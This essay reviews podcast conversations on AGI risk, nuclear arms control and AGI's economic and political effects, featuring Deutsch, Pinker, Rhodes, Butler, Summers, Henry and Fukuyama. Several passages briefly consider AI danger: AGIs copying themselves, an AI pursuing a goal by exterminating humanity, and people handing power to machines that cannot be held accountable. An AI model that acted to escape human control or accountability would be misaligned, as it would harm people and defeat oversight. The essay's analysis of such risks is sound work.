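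Deutsch's theory has a different gap, which is speed. Universality concerns which computations a machine can do, not how fast it does them. A mind of the same kind as ours could still be a formidable rival if it thought a thousand times faster. The interviewer in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an episode of another podcast, was puzzled by Deutsch's belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do. In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch's evidence was that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion. That success is real, but it comes from raising human children, and a dangerous adult can't make a million copies of himself, whereas an AGI might.

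Walker pressed Pinker and Deutsch on how much effort should go into safety. He cited the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate that roughly 300 people were working on AI or machine learning for every one working on AGI safety. Pinker said every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. Deutsch compared AGI safety to starship safety, which nobody can study before knowing how starships will work. He thought the safety of existing AI was an ordinary matter of setting standards, as with driverless cars, and recalled that a steam locomotive killed a member of Parliament on the first day of its public demonstration.

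Pinker likewise expected the real problems to emerge as people built particular systems and saw the harm they did. Engineers made railways and cars safer this way. But learning from accidents doesn't help with one that kills everyone, because nobody is left to learn from it.

Pinker had argued that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be stupid enough to release a dangerous one. Walker then asked whether the worst or least competent developers mattered more than typical ones, especially if cutting corners on safety got them to AGI sooner. Pinker replied that sophisticated systems need large organisations, which operate under ordinary constraints, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat every technology company and government. He was less sure about someone using AI to engineer a virus, and said "we don't know the answer." He dismissed as preposterous the idea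 of an AI that cures cancer by exterminating humanity. Deutsch agreed with all of this as far as present AI was concerned.

Neither man discussed competition between companies. Competitors are among the ordinary constraints on a large company, and they can push it to act hastily. This is the most serious omission in the dialogue, because the danger Walker described doesn't require anyone to be stupid or malicious.

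Pinker and Deutsch were both more willing to consider stopping research on viruses. Pinker could imagine halting "gain of function" work, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Deutsch said there might be a case for a moratorium in some circumstances, but that the people most worth stopping would ignore it.

### How much a small chance matters

When Walker asked about P(doom), Pinker defended the general practice of putting numbers on beliefs. He had been following a prediction market on whether Harvard's president would have to resign, and thought its price responded sensibly to events. But he conceded that when people know almost nothing about a question, they may be picking numbers at random.

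Deutsch rejects such probabilities and also objected to how people use them. Someone who answers "one in a million" has already lost the argument, he said, because the other person will reply that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad and that preventing it justifies any sacrifice.

That conclusion holds only if the loss is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 8,000 deaths, which would justify a substantial but not unlimited effort. The stakes are much higher for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, because they also count everyone who would never be born.

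Walker ended by asking how large that future could be. He cited an argument from the philosopher William MacAskill and the writer Holden Karnofsky that, at 2 per cent growth a year, the economy would be about 10<sup>86</sup> times its present size after 10,000 years, which would require an implausible amount of output from every atom within reach. Deutsch accepted that any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces the space a civilisation can fill, because even one spreading at the speed of light fills a volume that grows only with the cube of time. But he thought it absurd to draw pessimistic conclusions about so long a period from today's physics. People might build computers out of particles smaller than atoms, and he knew of no lower limit on the energy a computation needs. Pinker added that growth can consist of better knowledge and cures, without more material.

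Deutsch's optimism makes his complaint about P(doom) harder to defend. If progress has no limit, extinction would destroy an unlimited future, so even a tiny chance of it looks terrible. He can still say that nobody knows the chance, but he has less reason to mock people for thinking the loss would be immense.

### What nuclear weapons suggest about control

In *Richard Rhodes* (July 2023), Walker asked the historian how closely the making of the atomic bomb resembles the development of AGI. Rhodes said it reminded him more of novels, films and comic books, each of which had set off a moral panic. He worried that people would lose the ability to tell truth from lies, but he said nothing about AI causing extinction. His comments on the bomb itself are more useful.

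Rhodes counted about 13 occasions in the Cold War when a nuclear exchange might have started. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, two of the three officers in charge of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire its nuclear torpedoes and the third refused. Walker asked whether the world had survived by dumb luck or whether so many escapes showed that it is hard to start a nuclear war by mistake, and Rhodes said it was dumb luck.

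Walker's alternative is more plausible than that answer suggests. If each of the 13 had carried a 50 per cent risk, the world would have had about one chance in 8,000 of getting through them all. At 10 per cent each, the chance would have been about one in four, and at 1 per cent, 88 per cent. Survival is therefore good evidence against a risk as high as 50 per cent, but weak evidence against a risk of 10 per cent or less. Even a full-scale war might not cause extinction. Rhodes said that the smoke could cool the planet enough to end farming and starve 90 per cent of humanity or more, but if a tenth of today's population survived, that would be 800 million people.

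The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that an arms race can continue after the rival that prompted it stops being a threat. Its scientists wanted to beat Germany, whose programme never produced a working reactor. When the German threat faded in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and he was probably the only one who did. He later said that most of the others had stayed out of scientific curiosity. Rhodes called this cruel, because the scientists he interviewed had wanted to end the war with Japan and save lives. On either account, the scientists had found new reasons to continue. In the later dialogue, Pinker wondered whether anyone would have paid for the bomb without the war. Deutsch thought that peace would only have delayed it.

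The record on the spread of nuclear weapons is more encouraging. In the 1960s John F. Kennedy feared that there would soon be dozens of nuclear states, but there are nine. In *Richard Butler* (November 2024), Walker asked the former Australian ambassador for disarmament whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had caused this restraint or merely reflected it. Under the treaty, countries without the bomb promised never to get it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards giving theirs up. Butler called the treaty the cornerstone of arms control and said that every country that joined had kept its word.

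The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while it was a member. Swedish scientists told Rhodes that they had stopped because one or two hydrogen bombs could destroy their whole country, so a few small weapons seemed pointless. South Korea stopped after the United States threatened to withdraw its troops. The treaty probably helped most where governments were undecided, as in Australia, where Butler remembers that the decision not to build a bomb was very close.

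The treaty was due to lapse or be renewed in 1995, and many members were angry that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Butler proposed political promises to go with the extension, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and about sixteen delegates settled the deal over dinner at his New York apartment. India then blocked the test ban at a Geneva conference that required consensus. Butler submitted an identical text to the United Nations General Assembly as an Australian proposal, and the Assembly adopted it.

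Walker saw a flaw in the test ban, which can't enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it. The 1968 treaty needed only three named countries and any 40 others. He suggested setting a low threshold and adding members later. Butler agreed that this might be sensible, but said that in such negotiations "you get what you can."

Walker also thought the world "got lucky" that making a nuclear weapon leaves such a large footprint. A country needs big plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and inspectors can compare the material going in with what comes out. Butler recalled a case in which the figures didn't match because somebody had made a hole in the machinery and was catching material in a bottle. Walker imagined a technology just as destructive that left no such footprint. Butler said that biological weapons already come closer to this, since so many of their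 ingredients have innocent uses. The difficulty of detecting such weapons is the most important limit on nuclear arms control as a model, because a treaty against something inspectors can't find depends largely on trust.

Butler thinks that even with inspections, the only safe course is to eliminate nuclear weapons. In 1996 he chaired the Canberra Commission, a group of experts who argued that as long as any state has such weapons, others will want them, someone is bound to use them one day by accident or by decision, and any use would be catastrophic. Walker called this the most elegant and compelling case for elimination.

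"Bound" is too strong, because the annual risk could fall. A constant risk, however small, would make the weapons' use almost certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance that anyone ever uses them again is only about 18 per cent. Rhodes described to Walker a way of reducing the risk in stages. Countries would first move their warheads into buildings beside the missiles, then 20 miles away, and then further, until a launch took six months to prepare instead of minutes. Some deterrence would remain, because each side could rearm if another cheated, but every country would have to give inspectors access everywhere.

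## What AGI would do to economies and political history

Even if AGI kills no one, it could change how people earn a living and who governs them. Walker discussed that prospect with the economist Larry Summers in October 2024 and with Ken Henry, a former head of the Australian Treasury, in April 2025. In August 2025 he published an interview about it with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The three disagree about whether a shortage of intelligence is what holds economies and governments back.

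### How fast an economy could grow

In *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (2024), Walker said that interviewing Summers felt a little like talking to Adam Smith in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was then on the board of OpenAI and spent about a day a week on its business. He could learn about the technology from the people building it, but he was also talking about a company he helped oversee.

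Summers believes the great turning points in history come from technology. By his calculation, only 7 per cent of the people who have ever lived are alive now, yet two-thirds of all GDP in history dates from his lifetime. He added that the next 50 years could bring three times as much output as all of history so far. That projection doesn't require AGI, because if his figure for the past is right, growth of about 3 per cent a year, close to the recent world average, would be enough.

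Economic growth has sped up over thousands of years, and Walker asked how likely AI was to start a period in which it averaged ten times today's rate. Summers took this to mean productivity doubling every four years, or growing about 19 per cent a year. He found that hard to imagine, because there are limits to how quickly people can put up a building or make a plan. But he thought a marked acceleration was very possible. People before the Industrial Revolution could not have imagined the growth that followed it, and AI, unlike fire or electricity, might improve itself.

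Some people expect a singularity, in which growth gets faster every year because AI does research, the research raises output, and the extra output funds more research. Summers doubted this for a reason related to Baumol's cost disease, which Walker later raised with Gross. When something becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it but often spend less on it overall, so the fastest-improving sectors tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Summers cited the economist William Nordhaus on lighting, which improved by 8 to 10 per cent a year for many decades. Candle-making was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, but nobody now thinks of lighting as an important sector.

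An economy's growth is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by size. If half the economy grows by 20 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow, the whole grows by 10 per cent. Once the fast-growing sector's share of the economy has fallen to a tenth, the whole grows by 2 per cent.

How much this slows growth depends on how many activities stay slow. Summers's example was that 20 minutes of intimacy between two people will always take 20 minutes. Legal advice and accounting, however, have no fixed duration. Walker had also asked about research, and Summers answered with an argument about spending. The feedback loop Walker described depends on whether AI can speed up every step of research, and some steps, such as the clinical trials Pinker mentioned, are hard to speed up.

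Walker had asked what share of AI researchers' present tasks AI would do within five years. Summers said he would be surprised by less than 25 per cent or more than 75, and he refused to narrow the range when Walker suggested about half. Given what models can do two years later, 25 per cent looks like a safe minimum. But even 75 per cent would not be enough for a runaway loop, which needs AI to do nearly all the work. If AI did 75 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go four times as fast. At 25 per cent, it would go only a third faster.

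Summers thinks America's past growth was steady because an economy at the technological frontier can create and apply only so much new technology at a time, and because the workforce, and the investment that goes with it, grow at a fairly stable rate. He didn't draw this conclusion, but his explanation suggests that if AI could do people's jobs, companies could expand their workforce by buying chips, and birth rates would no longer limit its growth.

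Chips would then become the constraint. Summers already expected them to be the main physical limit on AI in the near term, followed by energy, which Walker returned to two years later in his episode with Tim Nelson. But when Walker asked which bottleneck people underrated, Summers first named ideas, meaning new ways to improve reasoning, use computing power efficiently and generate training data.

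Walker finished by asking why academic economists expected so little from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who had won the Nobel Prize in economics that week, had predicted that AI would raise productivity by about 0.6 per cent over ten years. A worker who now produces $100 worth of goods an hour would then produce $100.60 worth. If productivity doubled every four years, the same worker would produce about $566 worth after ten years.

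Summers objected that Acemoglu had left out faster scientific progress and better decisions. That is a serious omission, because most of the argument for rapid growth depends on these effects. Summers also compared the estimate with old forecasts that the world would need five mainframe computers or fewer than a million mobile phones. Those examples are weak evidence, since people remember the forecasts that were far too low and forget the technologies that disappointed.

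Tyler Cowen, whose grants programme supported Walker, has written a good deal about slow growth, but AI hardly features in his appearances on the show. Walker's list of topics for *Back To The Future*, their November 2020 interview, includes the "Great Stagnation" (Cowen's name for the slowdown in Western productivity growth since 1973) and whether ideas are getting harder to find, but not AI. AI doesn't come up in *Talent Is That Which Is Scarce* (May 2022) either. In 2024, Cowen explained to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, why he didn't expect AI to produce explosive growth.

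### Who would earn the income

Summers made no forecast about jobs. Henry discussed them before a Sydney audience in *Ken Henry — What Killed the Reform Era?* (2025). Early in 2008, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd had called Henry onto his plane and asked, without context, what was the worst that could happen. Rudd was thinking about what became the global financial crisis. Walker imagined a prime minister asking the same question about human-level AI arriving by 2027, in a country where half the workforce does knowledge work. He thought this scenario unlikely but worth preparing for.

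Henry said that political leaders would have to decide how far to let AI replace accountable humans. He also thinks AI may end a pattern that has held since the Industrial Revolution, in which machines have raised real wages by making workers more productive without pushing people out of production. In his view, this worked because people's minds remained indispensable. Most citizens earn the money they spend by helping to produce things. If half of them lost that income, the companies selling AI might make a fortune while fewer and fewer people could afford to buy anything.

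Henry argued that this would not make income vanish. He cited Say's law, the principle that the value of what an economy produces must equal the value of what it consumes, broadly defined. The income workers lost would go to others, mainly the owners of the machines, and a government could tax them and pay everyone else. But Henry doubted that Australia could collect the tax, because so much of the potential tax base is overseas. International efforts had achieved little, and he was pessimistic about them after the 2024 American election.

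In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker asked Fukuyama about a longer-term scenario in which, by the end of the century, machines can do all economically valuable work and people live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Business now gives ambitious people an outlet for what Fukuyama calls megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior to others. Walker asked where they would turn instead.

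Fukuyama said that Donald Trump and Elon Musk had already taken their megalothymia into politics, with terrible consequences. He thinks a basic income will never be tenable because people get their dignity from work and are too proud to take money merely for existing. He also doesn't believe that work will run out, because human desires have no limit and even billionaires still want to do more.

Walker replied that people might still have projects but not paid ones, if AI could do the same things much more cheaply. Fukuyama never really answered this. Unlimited desires guarantee that there will always be more to produce, but not that anyone will pay a human to produce it. Given his point about pride, the prospect is worse, because people could lose their wages and then resent the money that replaced them.

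Walker saw a flaw in some people's hope that everyone could live like the landed gentry of earlier centuries. The gentry could enjoy their leisure because they were masters and had other people's recognition. People made redundant by machines would lack this.

### Who should control the companies

Walker reminded Summers that if OpenAI built AGI in the next few years, Summers would be one of nine people who decided whether it had done so. Walker asked him for a "Larry Summers checklist" of conditions under which the government should nationalise AI.

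Summers didn't accept that there should be a point at which the government nationalises AI. Computing has transformed the armed forces and the economy since the 1960s, and he thinks nationalising it would have been a mistake. The United States also put a man on the moon without nationalising the effort, although the government exercised enormous control over it. He was open to public ownership of some parts of AI but would not say which.

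The moon landing is an imperfect precedent because the US government paid for it and could set the terms, whereas AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Summers wanted officials to know the technology well and stay close to the leading firms, but he warned that committing to a single structure could do great damage if it was the wrong one. He said both presidents he had worked for, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, would have favoured gradual steps through several channels.

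Summers was similarly cautious about secrecy. Walker pointed out that the Soviet Union had 20 to 30 people inside the Manhattan Project and assumed that China was already stealing from AI labs. Summers replied that nineteenth-century Americans struggled to copy British textile mills because a blueprint wasn't enough to make a factory work, and that too much secrecy could slow America's own progress. The comparison fits the knowledge of how to train a model but not the finished model, because a thief who copied the model's files would have a working product.

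OpenAI was considering changing from a non-profit that controlled a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. When Walker asked how this would change OpenAI's incentives, Summers said that a public benefit corporation can be just as responsible as a non-profit, that commercial motives can dominate non-profit hospitals too, and that OpenAI needed a form that could raise capital. The hospital example shows that non-profit status is a weak safeguard, but not that a company with shareholders would be equally careful, and the need for capital itself creates commercial pressure.

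### Whether governments lack intelligence

Summers expects AI to improve economic policy. Weather forecasts have gained about a day of range every decade, so a five-day forecast is now as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. He suspects that economic forecasting is also far from its limits, and that AI may help predict crashes. He acknowledges that economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict. For poor countries, he expects the greatest benefit to come from the spread of practical knowledge, because what people know anywhere would be available nearly everywhere.

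Walker doubted that a lack of intelligence had held back the Obama administration in the financial crisis, when Summers was one of its chief economic advisers. A plan to let bankruptcy courts reduce mortgage debts failed because it could not get 60 votes in the Senate. Summers answered that the plan's opponents had also worried, with some reason, that it would set off a wave of bankruptcies. He conceded that the administration's stimulus was too small because of Congress, not because its economists had miscalculated. But he thought politicians would have been more willing to support the right amount if economists had been able to show clearly what it was. He compared this to medicine, where quacks sell cures for the common cold but not for broken arms, which doctors know how to treat.

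Henry's experience suggests the opposite. He led a thousand-page Australian tax review, and told Walker that the elegance of some of its proposals was their biggest flaw. He said an AI could no doubt write a better and shorter review, but governments would be even less likely to carry it out. He blames politicians who promise as little as possible at elections and then believe they have no mandate for anything else. He has also found that the more politicians know, the less courageous they are.

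Summers's argument works best when people disagree about the facts, and less well when they understand a policy but expect it to lose them money or votes. If most reforms fail for Henry's reasons, policy would still change at the pace of elections even if AI could quickly make advice very good.

Henry sees value in computers in government. Walker approached AI indirectly, by asking him what offices were like when he joined the Treasury in 1984. Departments still had pools of typists. Henry had spent a month at university coding a small economic model on punch cards, but at the Treasury he built one from scratch in about two hours with an early spreadsheet program. He said that without such software Australia would not have got its consumption tax in 2000.

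Walker then asked how ministers and officials would work together once AI could produce a well-researched brief in hours. "What makes you think there will be a minister?" Henry replied. He imagined a country whose only human official is a prime minister called Dave, advised by an AI called HAL. The names come from the astronaut and the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When a region that floods every few years floods again, Dave wants to send help as usual. HAL tells him that is stupid because he can't keep supporting something unsustainable.

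The joke was about control. Henry thinks that even if HAL is right about the floods, Dave can't hand over responsibility for moral questions, because HAL can imitate empathy but Dave can't trust it. Henry would keep human checks and balances, and would want more than one HAL so that Dave heard different advice. Henry could not imagine any of this happening within two years.

He expected ministers to use less powerful AI for research but keep human advisers. Ministers want someone they can tell off, and they don't want an assistant that guesses their private ambitions and tailors its advice to them. These are reasons to keep some officials, but not necessarily many.

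Walker noted that the two lowest grades had shrunk from about half of the Australian Public Service in the 1980s to about 5 per cent now, and asked how much of today's service human-level AI could automate. Henry gave no figure but said the question scared him nearly to death. When machines took over typing, officials moved up to work that needed judgement, and AGI would take over that work too.

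### Whether AI restarts history

In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy satisfies human nature better than any other political system, partly because it recognises people as equals. He used "History" to mean the development of political systems, and he thought there was no better system left to develop. He did not mean that wars and crises would stop, or that every country would soon become a democracy.

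Walker thought AI might cause History to begin again. Fukuyama had warned in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology could alter human nature, and that liberal democracy might then no longer be the system that suits it best. Walker extended this warning to AIs, which he described as possible posthumans made of silicon. He called AGI by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible", though in December 2025 he told Gross that AGI that soon would greatly surprise him.

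Fukuyama answered that Walker had put the argument too narrowly, because technology can change which political systems are viable without changing human nature. Mass production favoured centralised government in the nineteenth century. People expected the internet to spread power and strengthen democracy, but it spread information so widely that citizens no longer share trusted sources of fact. He said there can be no end of history unless technological development ends.

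On this view, History never stopped, so AI can't restart it. The view also makes the original thesis much weaker, since liberal democracy may be the best system only for the technology of its time. Fukuyama said his thesis would have failed if China were the leading power in 50 years and everybody wanted to imitate it. He thought the world was already halfway there, partly because democracies were performing so badly.

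Walker asked whether AI would help or hinder democracy in China, and mentioned Cowen's suggestion that language models might spread American ways of thinking there. Fukuyama doubted it, because Chinese companies can train their models on Chinese writing. He declined to guess further, saying that Thomas Edison could have foreseen almost none of the uses of electricity.

He still regards biotechnology as the more fundamental challenge, because it could change what people are as well as how they behave. Liberalism and democracy are based on the idea that humans are equal. Rich families might use gene editing to separate themselves biologically from everyone else, and then demand different rights. Governments might breed people to be compliant, which labour camps and propaganda failed to achieve because they could not overcome human nature. He also opposes greatly extending lifespans, because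 he thinks societies need old generations to make way for new ones.

AI also raises the question of whether machines could be the equals of humans. Fukuyama thinks a machine would need feelings, not just convincing behaviour, to count as human, and he doesn't know how anyone could check. Walker pointed out that AIs might win rights whether or not they felt anything, if millions of people came to believe they were conscious. A Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, already believed this of one of the company's models. Fukuyama said only "maybe", but Walker's point is a good one, since voters don't need a theory of consciousness to change the law.

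### Handing decisions to machines

Fukuyama thought the big political issue was whether people would give machines real power over human lives, and he suspected they would. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, an episode of his own podcast, he treats delegating such power as an existential threat and predicts that people will delegate too much.

Walker asked whether a superintelligence could design a better system than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it unlikely to get the answer right, at least at first. He said that what works in China may not work in India, or may work in only some Indian states, and that the best leaders draw on experiences that help them understand other people. He expected political systems to evolve by trial and error. He also asked how people would react if the superintelligence recommended handing power to machines.

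His account of how people delegate makes the matter less clear. He told Walker that an organisation should let its lower ranks decide as much as possible, because they know the local conditions. Generals, for example, should set broad aims and leave the rest to lieutenants, much as Toyota let any assembly worker stop the production line. But people should be given only as much authority as their ability warrants. The US Federal Reserve can trust its economists with difficult judgements, while airport security staff need simple rules.

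If only ability mattered, the same rule would favour giving machines more power as they improved. Fukuyama could reply that machines lack local knowledge, but that becomes less true as people connect them to more records and sensors. Henry's point about accountability is a better reason not to give them more power. A lieutenant knows that the general can dismiss him for misusing his authority. Nobody has worked out how to hold a machine accountable in a similar way once the general can't do without it.
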